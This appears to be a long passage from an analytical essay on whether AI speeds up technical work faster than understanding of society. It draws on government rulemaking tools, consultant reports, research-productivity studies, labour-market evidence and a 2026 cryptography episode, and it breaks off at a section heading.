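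Some of the criteria are easy to check, such as whether a regulation merely repeats a law. Others concern whether a regulation's costs appear to outweigh its benefits or whether it holds back innovation. The slides list only legal texts as the model's source material, and these texts contain almost no evidence on either question. DOGE promised to add economic analysis later.

The process also favoured deletion, which DOGE told staff was "the default case". Employees had to write three or four sentences of explanation to keep a section that the model would delete, but only one to delete a section that the model would keep. Lambert's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* reproduces the *Post* report, in which a HUD employee said the tool had sometimes misread a law and wrongly concluded that a regulation went beyond it. If it did this for even 2% of 200,000 regulations,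 staff would have to catch 4,000 mistakes, each with deletion as the default.

According to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*, DOGE claimed in its slides that SweetREX would cut the time needed to review more than 100,000 comments by 93%, from about 36 hours to 2.4. The 36-hour estimate for human reviewers allows about 1.3 seconds per comment. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that reviews often took weeks, even for rules that the department wanted out quickly.

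DOGE's deadline of 20 January 2026 has passed, and it's still hard to tell what the tool did. FedScoop could not establish whether HUD had repealed or written any rule with it, and HUD's public list of its AI uses does not include it. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes both HUD and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as users of SweetREX. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, HUD has withheld over 100 documents about DOGE's use of AI to pick regulations, under an exemption meant to protect officials' internal discussions.

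### Rules that nobody can trace to AI

The legal scholar Bridget Dooling argues that US agencies' secrecy about which regulations they write with AI protects those regulations from challenge. Her paper's abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), takes it as given that agencies use AI this way. Readers can't reliably recognise AI's writing, and courts presume that officials have done their jobs properly unless someone shows otherwise, so anyone who wants to challenge a rule for improper use of AI lacks the evidence to start.

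The lawsuits so far have mostly sought records. Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposes many of the administration's policies, sued HUD and three other agencies, which denied its allegations in their January answer (*Democracy Forward Foundation v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management*, 2026). Student Defense (2026), which represents students, sued the Education Department after waiting about three months for records on AI in its rulemaking. Former officials quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* describe a court overturning a rule drafted with AI as a risk, not something that has happened.

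US agencies have moved faster on using AI to review public comments, as the British government does, than on using it to draft rules. The same article reports that several agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, use or are testing AI to handle comments. Ascher suggests they first try it on comments from past rules and compare the results with their own earlier analysis. This would measure how often a model misses significant comments, provided that staff found those comments the first time.

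### Advice for ministers

Governments also commission analysis. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government, under a contract worth about A$440,000, on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited academic works that did not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report in October, disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and agreed to refund part of the fee.

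Neither the consultancy nor the department caught the invented references before publication. The department maintained that the report's findings and recommendations had not changed. Rudge noticed that the corrected version often replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had never rested on a particular source. Checking whether the recommendations follow from the evidence takes far longer than looking up references, because it means redoing much of the analysis.

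Most policy researchers now use AI, largely without training. The Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM), an American professional body, surveyed 322 of its members in April and May 2026. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) summarises the answers:

| Answer | Share of members |
|---|---|
| Used a general AI assistant in the past year | 84% |
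| Used AI coding tools | 29% |
| Taught themselves to use AI | 80% |
| Received training from an employer or university | 16% |
| Worry about accuracy, reliability or usefulness | 80% |
| Want clearer standards for disclosing AI use | 91% |

Members with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply, and the survey did not test whether AI had improved anyone's analysis. But four-fifths of respondents worry about accuracy and only one in five feels very confident about using AI well, so many probably rely on results they don't feel able to check.

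AI can now do much more than the assistants that most of them use. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, has built a system called Paperwright that produces economics papers from a short request. In *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (2026), a Technology Policy Institute podcast, he describes asking it how Britain's minimum wage increase affected jobs, incomes and poverty. Three hours later, it had written 90 pages. AI also writes most of Econvitals, his website on the state of the economy.

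Furman is therefore willing to let AI do much of the work of junior staff at such a council, including gathering data, estimating effects and drafting. A minister would still have to decide whether to believe the paper. Britain raises its minimum wage across the whole country at once, so researchers have no neighbouring state to compare it with. They often compare areas where the increase affects many workers with areas where it affects few, which again means assuming parallel trends. The podcast's host, Scott Wallsten, asked how lawmakers will choose which studies to believe when every side in a debate can produce a competent-looking one overnight. The same difficulty applies to automated policy papers and forecasts of a policy's effects.

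### Where the saved time goes

British officials argue that Consult improves decisions indirectly, by giving analysts more time to think about responses they no longer have to sort. The UK's science and technology department (DSIT) expects analysts to "dive deeper into the data", according to *Consult*, its record of the tool. Scottish officials who tried Consult told the department that it saved them "a heck of a lot of time" and let them start the analysis sooner, according to Think Digital Partners' *Scottish Government debuts AI in public consultations* (2025). DOGE likewise promised that SweetREX would free HUD's staff for "high-value work".

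The Scottish comments are the best available evidence for this case, but they are weak because the department selected them and they are about saving time, not making better decisions. Staff in that first trial also read all 2,000 responses by hand (PublicTechnology, *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major*, 2025), so they had less time to spare than they will in later consultations. The DWP evaluation covered how Consult's sorting compares with people's and whether it treats disabled respondents fairly, but not what analysts did with the hours they saved.

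How agencies use the saved time depends on what managers want. Zerzan wanted more rules, so the Transportation Department would probably use any saved time to produce them. Ascher proposes instead that agencies generate only as much text as their staff have time to review properly. DOGE advertised a fifteenfold increase in output in its slides.

Sorting responses faster may also make little difference to the decision. The DWP's consultation closed on 30 June 2025. The next day, before anyone could have analysed the responses even with AI, ministers shelved the government's most contested benefit restriction because many of their own MPs were about to vote against it.

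So far AI has sped up government paperwork, at least in consultations, but there is little sign that it has helped governments predict the effects of their policies. Governments could test whether it can. American agencies already publish the predicted costs and benefits of their major rules. If they disclosed which analyses AI had helped to write, researchers could compare the predictions made with and without AI against the rules' actual costs. Benefits would be harder to measure, because researchers would have to estimate what would have happened without each rule, such as how many more people would have died without a rule on vehicle brakes.

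## The fields compared: what cross-field studies measure

Each field discussed so far has had its own measure of progress, such as solved problems in mathematics or releases in software. Some studies apply one measure to many fields, but the ranking depends on the measure they choose. When the measure is papers, the easiest thing to count, the study of society ranks ahead of mathematics and physics.

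*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) compares five measures of research productivity. Papers, citations, and speed at writing and coding have risen with AI use, while novelty and breakthroughs have not risen as much. However, the studies it cites on breakthroughs all predate the 2026 solutions to mathematics problems.

### Papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before a journal publishes them. To detect the use of language models, they compared word frequencies in abstracts written before 2023 with those in GPT-3.5's rewrites of the same abstracts. They counted an author as an "adopter" from the first paper whose abstract resembled the rewrites. They then compared the change in each adopter's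 output with that of similar authors who showed no sign of using a model.

| Archive | Main fields | Preprints | Rise in papers after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSRN | Social science, law, humanities | 676,000 | 59.8% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 221,000 | 52.9% |
| arXiv | Mathematics, physics, computer science | 1.2 million | 36.2% |

Wei's law would suggest the opposite order. The order is probably reversed because these early models helped mostly with writing, which needs no verifier. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained about 89% on SSRN and bioRxiv and 43% on arXiv, while authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained between 24% and 46%. If the models had mainly improved people's experiments or proofs, it is not obvious why non-native speakers of English would have gained more.

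By the bottleneck formula, a 59.8% gain would mean that AI had taken over about 37% of the work on a paper, if it did that part instantly. The share for arXiv would be 27%. The difference is plausible, since a legal argument consists mostly of text.

These percentages may overstate AI's effect. Kusumegi and colleagues can detect adoption only when someone posts a paper, so detected adoption tends to coincide with a productive period. If someone finishes a long project, writes it up as three papers and uses a model for the first, the other two would be counted as an effect of the model. The detector also uses only abstracts and cannot identify which co-author used the model.

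The data end in June 2024, before reasoning models and coding agents became available. In Anthropic's randomised trial two years later, social scientists with a coding agent posted no more papers than the control group. The two results are compatible because the control group could already use chatbots for writing.

The extra papers are also harder to judge by their style. Kusumegi and colleagues measured how complex each abstract was with the Flesch reading ease score:

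score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A text with 15 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word scores about 56 for reading ease, while one with 25 and 1.9 scores about 21, which is much harder to read. Harder prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in a journal or at a conference among papers with no sign of AI, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern.

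Publication is a crude measure of quality, especially for papers on SSRN. The papers dated from 2023 or later, so they had at most 18 months to appear in a journal, and social scientists often wait longer. Other signs of carelessness have become more common. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million medical papers that found one invented reference per 277 papers in early 2026, compared with one per 2,828 in 2023.

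### Hours saved

In a survey by Google researchers and academic partners, 637 American and British scientists reported that AI saves them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science: Early Insights*). For someone who works 45 hours a week, that is a speed-up of about 1.2 times.

The figure is an average over all disciplines, so it cannot show whether economists save more time than chemists. It is also based on the scientists' own estimates, which can be badly wrong. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had cut their working time by 20%, but AI had increased it by 19%.

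Nearly half of the scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests all ten. If AI raises that number to fifteen but the laboratory can still test only ten, the backlog grows by five a month. The laboratory gains only if AI also helps it choose the ten best. The scientists also reported spending substantial time checking AI's work and leaning towards safer questions. In an interview in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu said that the tasks AI does less well still limit discovery.

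Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) compares fields using about 207,000 research sessions. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7% of the research sessions in Claude Code, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Physical tasks hardly appeared. Researchers used Claude mostly for data analysis and writing. They used it much less for generating ideas and collecting data, which they considered the most important parts of their work.

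Anthropic's economists also used a model to estimate that current AI could multiply research output by 2.02 in statistics and 1.96 in computer science. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that the factor reaches 15 to 16 if AI does everything except physical work. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that laboratory work holds back biology and chemistry.

On this measure, the computational fields lead and the laboratory sciences follow, as Wei's law would predict. However, the figures come from scenarios rather than observed gains, and they rest partly on a language model's ratings of which tasks AI can do. By the bottleneck formula, a 16-fold speedup requires that physical work and everything else AI cannot speed up make up only about 6% of a project.

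Data on how researchers use AI often leave out the study of society. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) examined more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. They compared seven fields, from mathematics to biology, but included no social sciences or humanities. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use.

### Accuracy against older methods

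Scientists can also compare AI with the methods they used before. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) collects 2,507 comparisons of methods from 268 papers published between 2000 and early 2025. In 1,122 of them, a neural network replaced either a traditional statistical method or a simulation based on scientific laws. The table shows how often the network was more accurate and how often it needed less computing.

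| Field | Comparisons | More accurate, cheaper | More accurate, dearer | Less accurate, cheaper | Less accurate, dearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth and space sciences | 193 | 38% | 31% | 22% | 9% |
| Economics and finance | 134 | 25% | 53% | 1% | 22% |
| Physics, chemistry, materials and related fields | 369 | 22% | 31% | 26% | 22% |
| Engineering | 59 | 15% | 37% | 8% | 39% |
| Biology and medicine | 251 | 8% | 65% | 4% | 24% |

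Neural networks were more accurate in 78% of the comparisons in economics and finance but in only 53% of those in physics and related fields. Part of the difference comes from the methods they were compared with. In economics, AI mostly replaces statistical methods, which need little computation and are easier to beat. Physicists often compare it with detailed simulations, which are hard to beat on accuracy but take hundreds of times more computation to run. Manso and colleagues calculated how often networks would be more accurate in each field if only this mix of methods mattered. The actual rate was 4.5 percentage points higher than calculated in economics and finance, and 9.3 points lower in the physics group.

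Economics does well in these comparisons because they involve prediction, for example of share prices, and researchers can score predictions against data the model has not seen. The comparisons do not cover causal questions, such as whether a subsidy raised employment. When economists can easily check AI's output, it seems to help them about as much as it helps natural scientists.

The sample has other biases. Researchers who propose a neural network are more likely to publish when it wins, and only 13% of the comparisons from economics and finance quantify the computation required. The sample also ends before coding agents became common.

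### Breadth and retractions

AI can help individual researchers while narrowing what their field studies. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. According to Castellacci and colleagues' summary, researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as others and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI adoption reduced the range of topics studied by 4.63% and engagement between scientists by 22%, as work moved towards areas with plenty of data.

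Ambitious researchers may adopt AI sooner, which would explain some of AI users' lead in papers and citations. Citations also measure attention as much as quality. Tan, Chen and Bu (2026) found in *Translating AI into scientific impact* that papers citing AI research generally receive more citations, but that the advantage varies substantially between fields.

Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, extended the comparison to 46 fields, including the social sciences and humanities. They had a language model read the abstracts of 227 million works published since 1960 and identify those that used AI to collect or analyse data. In most fields, the share of work on the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher for AI-based work than for other work.

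By contrast, Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted language models then cited more books and newer, slightly less-cited papers. The two findings concern different uses of AI. Machine-learning methods need large datasets, so they draw researchers to topics that have them. A chatbot can point researchers to papers they would otherwise have missed.

Castro-Torres and colleagues also compared how often journals retracted, or withdrew, published papers. After adjusting for year, language and type of publication, they found that journals retracted AI-based work more often than other work in every field of the social sciences and humanities. These gaps were the largest in any domain, and in education, journals retracted about 12 of every 1,000 AI-based works. In the physical sciences and engineering, AI-based work had the highest retraction rate in only four of 17 fields.

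One would expect this pattern if AI-based errors slip through more often where checking is hard. But publishers often retract papers in batches after discovering that fraudsters have abused a journal's special issues. Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles in 2023 for such reasons. A few such journals could account for much of the retraction rate in education, regardless of how AI affected the quality of honest work.

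### Seven fields side by side

None of these studies covers all the fields compared here or counts settled results, so the table combines evidence from the individual fields.

| Field | Verifier | Verification cost | Effect on output | Effect on settled results | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proof checker | Minutes to a day of computing, plus reading the formal statement | 722 papers in a single release | 32 of the 100 most-mentioned open problems solved in six months; previous record, four in a year | Strong |
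| Software | Tests, then code review | Seconds for tests, hours or days for review | 2.5 times as many pull requests | 1.3 times as many releases | Fairly strong; large studies, mostly not randomised |
| Proteins | Laboratory measurement | Days to months | 200 million predicted structures, but only 2.5% more papers | 45–49% more measured structures | Moderate; one matched comparison |
| Materials | Making and measuring a sample | Months | 380,000 predicted stable crystals | A few samples, some of them disputed | Weak; the one large trial lost MIT's confidence |
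| Economics | Rerunning code; for causes, argument | Minutes for code, years for causes | 14% more projects started | No more papers submitted; effect on findings unknown | Moderate for output, weak for findings |
| History | The original document; for explanations, debate | Seconds per doubtful word, years for an explanation | Transcription for about a cent a page | More readable sources; effect on explanations unknown | Weak; small tests and projects' own accounts |
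| Ethics | Other philosophers' judgment | No agreed check on moral premises | More papers, in numbers nobody has counted | None shown | Very weak |

Gains in settled results mostly shrink from the top of the table to the bottom, but software and proteins are out of order. Programmers can run tests in seconds, yet software releases rose by less than the number of measured protein structures, which take months to measure. Software fits the explanation better if the verifier is the colleague who reviews the code rather than the tests. But choosing the verifier after seeing the result can make the explanation fit almost any field.

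The evidence is also weaker in fields where results are harder to check, partly because checking results is what lets people count them. Nobody could list the 100 most-mentioned problems in ethics and count how many of them philosophers had solved since June. For history and ethics, the table shows no measured gain in explanations or moral conclusions, but there may be one.

### Data, money or adoption

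Comparing tasks within one field avoids some of these problems, because the researchers and journals are the same. In the examples below, AI does better at the task whose results are easier to check. Coding agents reproduced more than 90% of the published social science results in one benchmark, but using agents did not lead social scientists to finish more papers. Models transcribe eighteenth-century letters almost perfectly, but the best of 18 models did badly at weighing conflicting views of China's examinations. Even in mathematics, AI's proofs are better than its explanations of them.

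Slow adoption probably doesn't explain the gap between mathematics and economics. In February 2026, economists and other social scientists were the heaviest users of Claude Code among scientists with public coding profiles, at up to 3.4%, while mathematicians were among the lightest, at about 1.4%, according to *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*. Castro-Torres and colleagues found exponential growth in AI methods in every field except mathematics and energy.

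Mathematics did not need wide adoption of AI, because AI companies solved many of its famous problems themselves. A field whose answers a computer can check doesn't have to wait for its own members to adopt the tools. Slow adoption may still partly explain history's position, since fewer than 1% of arts and humanities abstracts that reported a research method mentioned AI in 2024. That share probably understates AI use. In a sample of *PLOS ONE* articles, AI methods appeared in the full text of 11.2% of social science and humanities articles but in only 2.4% of their abstracts.

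Money is harder to rule out as an explanation. Software probably attracted the most commercial investment, and models became very good at writing code, but software releases rose by only about 30%. Google DeepMind built both AlphaFold and GNoME, but only AlphaFold led to a large, measured gain in laboratory results. So money does not guarantee a large gain in settled results. Nobody has yet spent as much on economics or law, so money remains a possible explanation there.

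Differences in training data are the strongest alternative to ease of checking as an explanation for AI's uneven progress across fields. Predictions about proteins and materials both have to be checked in a laboratory, but protein researchers had about 170,000 measured structures to learn from, while materials scientists had about 20,000 stable crystals known from experiments. In Manso and colleagues' comparison, earth and space scientists and the physics group test AI against nearly the same mix of older methods, and both can check predictions against numbers. Yet networks were more accurate and used fewer resources in 38% of the earth and space comparisons, against only 22% of those in the physics group. Manso and colleagues suggest that some problems have data that are easier to learn from, or older methods that leave more room for improvement.

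A verifier can also produce training data, as Lean did for AlphaProof, and AlphaFold trained on answers that laboratories had already checked. Historians have far more text, but it contains few explanations that anyone has been able to check. Better records of how historians reach their judgments might help a model imitate them, but developers would still need a way to tell good judgments from bad ones.

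## Does understanding of society fall behind? AI and jobs as a test

The worry that people learn to build things faster than they learn how those things affect them rests on an argument with five steps.

1. AI speeds up technical work, so people gain new technical abilities faster.
2. AI speeds up research on the social effects of those abilities much less.
3. Governments, companies and voters need to understand these effects to make good decisions.
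4. Nothing else, such as caution or slow adoption, makes up for the missing understanding.
5. Societies therefore handle new technology worse than they would if both kinds of knowledge had sped up equally.

Here, understanding society means knowing enough about how a policy or technology will affect people to guide decisions. The argument compares two speeds, so people could learn about their society faster than ever and still fall behind.

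### Where the argument comes from

The American sociologist William Ogburn named the problem "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that tools and machines usually change before laws and customs adapt, and that people suffer in between. One of his main examples was industrial accidents. American factories and railways installed dangerous machinery in the nineteenth century, but an injured worker usually had to sue and prove that the employer was at fault. Most states did not pass workers' compensation laws until the 1910s. Ignorance explains little of this delay, because American lawmakers could have copied the accident insurance that Germany introduced in 1884.

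The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the concern into advice in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that people may be unable to stop a dangerous technology for good, but they can influence which technologies arrive first. For example, a society is safer if it learns to make new vaccines quickly before anyone can engineer viruses, rather than after. Bostrom called this differential technological development. In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the idea from technologies to all kinds of knowledge, including philosophy, and called it differential intellectual progress. They wanted work on making AI safe to outpace work on making it more capable.

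Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described how the harm might come about in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure, and AI makes it much more powerful. It is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, so a police force that relies on AI may get better at reducing reports instead. Christiano's concern resembles Wei's law applied to a whole society. An employment agency could use AI to cut benefit claims, which are easy to count, without helping more people into good jobs.

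These writers argued mostly from examples and general reasoning, and none of them measured the gap. Employment is a good test of whether the gap exists, because governments badly want to know how AI affects jobs, and both governments and private companies already collect a great deal of data on work.

### What economists know about AI and jobs

AI did not cause mass layoffs in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman Sachs expects the "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year. If AI is affecting employment, the effect is probably on hiring.

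The best-known evidence comes from the payroll records of ADP, which handles pay for millions of American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) compared occupations more and less exposed to AI. By September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to others. In the paper's August 2026 revision, the gap had grown to 19%. It came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

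Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, looked for the effect of AI agents in particular.

1. They obtained records from OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. If a model ended its response by calling a software tool, for example to run code, they counted the response as agent use.
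2. For each company on the stock market, they estimated how its share price moved in weeks when agent use grew unusually fast, after allowing for the market as a whole. They called this its exposure to agents.
3. They compared exposure with later growth in job advertisements at 1,784 listed American companies.

Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months, or about seven fewer for the average company, which posts 334 a month. The difference was 4.73% in the six months after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025. Only advertisements for non-senior jobs fell significantly, and advertised wages did not fall.

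The measure of exposure is the weak point because it depends on investors' reactions over only about half a year at a time. Borri and colleagues checked it against companies' own reports and found a real but modest link. Companies with greater exposure were 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in the next six months, where the average chance was 5.5%. The largest fall in advertisements was in the health industry, a surprising place for agents to replace workers first, so exposure may partly reflect something else.

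Call centres seem an obvious place to look for AI's effect on jobs, since chatbots do similar work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* estimates that global call centre employment in 2026 was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, which had not happened once in the previous 62 quarters. The decline began in rich countries. Among workers in middle-income countries who moved to other jobs, only 10.8% went into better-paid fields such as technical support or software.

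In Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues instead that AI is fuelling the outsourcing industry's expansion overseas. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing in the Philippines, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still growing.

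Two studies found no effect on employment or unemployment. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, reported in October that its measures of AI use had no connection with either, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the US government's monthly household survey and found that unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but summer 2026 still did not stand out.

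### Why the results differ

Most of these findings can be true at once, because the researchers measured different things.

| Data | Result | What the data could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll records, US workers aged 22–25 | 19% gap between more and less exposed occupations | Other causes that hit exposed occupations harder |
| Job advertisements, listed US companies | 2.11% lower growth at more exposed companies | Small firms, and whether total employment changed |
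| Call centre headcounts, worldwide | 5.3% below the 2023 peak | Whether AI caused the fall |
| AI use and employment across US workers | No connection | Effects confined to a small group |
| Household survey, recent US graduates | No significant rise in unemployment | Graduates who took worse jobs |

A large effect on a small group almost disappears in national figures. Suppose young workers in exposed occupations make up 2% of the workforce. A 19% shortfall among them is 0.38% of all jobs. If three-quarters of the missing workers take other jobs or stay in education, unemployment rises by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is within the monthly American unemployment rate's margin of error of about 0.2 points.

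The payroll and advertisement studies also measure only relative changes. If exposed companies advertise fewer jobs and their less exposed competitors advertise more, Borri and colleagues would find an effect even if the total stayed the same. The payroll gap was also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, possibly because ADP's clients are not typical employers.

The hardest part is working out what would have happened without AI, a problem economists also face when they study subsidies and minimum wages. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the 2005–2019 trend would predict. Its researchers suggested that AI might be partly responsible, but so might higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap they measured persisted when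 they allowed for interest rates and left out technology companies. However, it shrank when they allowed for education, and some of the occupations had begun to diverge before generative AI. They therefore describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

The cause of weak hiring matters for policy. If high interest rates are the cause, the central bank can cut them, though at some risk of inflation. If AI is the cause, cheaper borrowing might help companies buy more AI. Gene Sperling, an adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care and education instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose work. A government can choose better between such plans if it knows how many jobs are missing because of AI and who would have had them.

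### How late the evidence came

The payroll study first documented the gap for young workers in August 2025, almost three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the study's November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that evidence "has struggled to keep pace with technological advancement".

Research on agents has had the same difficulty. Borri and colleagues published their findings about 14 months after the release of Claude Code 2.0. Agent use accounted for 8.5% of the tokens OpenRouter processed in September 2025 and 76.8% in September 2026, while the total number of tokens grew more than twentyfold. Some of that growth may come from customers who switched from other services, so it may overstate how fast AI use grew worldwide. Even so, the study's estimate covers the six months after the release, when agents did much less than they do now.

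### A cryptographic question answered in days

Experts answered a technical question much faster in the same month. Post-quantum cryptography is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption now in use. The main US standards rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattices, including a new quantum attack on some of these problems. Governments and companies needed to know whether the attack broke the standards.

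The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of experts, responded the same day. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack would need vastly more computing than older attacks, which were already far out of reach. The next day, Ryan (2026) explained in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results did not break lattice-based cryptography. On 3 December, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) reported that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

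A new attack can be important in theory and useless in practice. As a simplified example, suppose the old attack takes 2^n steps on a problem of size n, and the new one takes 2^(10 × (log₂ n)²).

| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2^100 steps | 2^441 steps |
| 10,000 | 2^10,000 steps | 2^1,766 steps |

The new attack is far better on large problems, but the old one is still better at size 100. Once experts trust the formula, they can plug in the sizes that the standards use and compare the answers. Economists have no comparable formula for what employment would be without AI.

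### Whether the comparison is fair

The panel took longer to answer than it seems, because Anthropic had given several panel members the results on 16 November, but two weeks is still far shorter than three years. More importantly, the comparison sets a narrow technical question against a broad social one. Fairlie and Wu answered a narrow social question in September, when they examined whether graduate unemployment had risen in the summer of 2026. CIRG could not predict whether better versions of the attack would eventually threaten the standards.

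Other cryptographic news that week was harder for the public to assess, because the people who knew the technical details kept them private. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat but urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the government would not say which encryption was affected and that the experts who could explain stayed quiet. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda had to work it out from the official advice. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of today's web traffic, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

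Acting on an answer also takes years. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could break the most widely used encryption methods. NIST published its first post-quantum standards 30 years later, and many systems still do not use them. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in current cryptography. The two companies had planned to take several more years to finish moving their own systems, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

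A smaller difference remains after these corrections. Cryptographers largely agreed on how dangerous the lattice attack was and on what to do next. CIRG advised organisations to keep switching to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level their systems can support, combine methods based on different mathematics, and make each method easy to replace. This advice is sensible whether or not the attack improves. Economists do not agree on how much AI has affected employment, and they have no such list of policies that would make sense however large the effect is.

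### Institutions or knowledge

The most serious objection to the argument is that knowledge rarely determines how fast things change. Kapoor and colleagues chart views of AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Others treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both the technology and the obstacles seriously. They see institutions as stabilising but in need of serious reform, and resilience (a society's ability to withstand harm and recover) as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

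*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. American factories took about 40 years to gain much productivity from electric power, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and routines around small motors. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the argument fails in two places. First, the obstacles that delay AI's effects also give people time to study them. Second, more research would help little where governments cannot or will not act on it, as with American workers' compensation and the slow switch to new encryption. British ministers likewise shelved a benefit restriction before anyone could have analysed the public's responses.

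The evidence on jobs fits this view so far. Nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, and with agent use growing very quickly, economists have found no economy-wide job losses. The view would look much weaker if employment in a large occupation collapsed within a year, before statisticians could establish why.

Knowing how AI affects jobs still helps lawmakers decide which reforms are worth making. Unemployment insurance pays people who lose their jobs whatever the cause, but American workers generally qualify only if they have recently earned wages. A graduate whom nobody has hired usually gets nothing. The payroll evidence suggests that AI mainly reduces the hiring of young people, and lawmakers who know this can see that the existing programme would miss many of the people affected. Kapoor and colleagues seem to agree that such evidence matters, since their new research organisation plans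 to study labour market disruption.

### Better data

Technical progress also helps people study society. Borri and colleagues measured AI use from about two quadrillion tokens and drew on the full text of 34.8 million job advertisements. Economists studying the spread of personal computers in the 1980s had no comparable data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also publish indicators that anyone can use to follow changes in the economy.

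This objection shows that social research is not standing still, but it is weaker against the claim that social research lags, because better data describe what happened in more detail without showing what would have happened otherwise. The payroll records and the household survey are both good sources, yet they still support different conclusions. Much of the new data also belongs to private companies. OpenRouter supplied its records under licence, and Borri and colleagues cannot share the originals, so other economists cannot simply rerun the analysis.

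### Societies have always learned late

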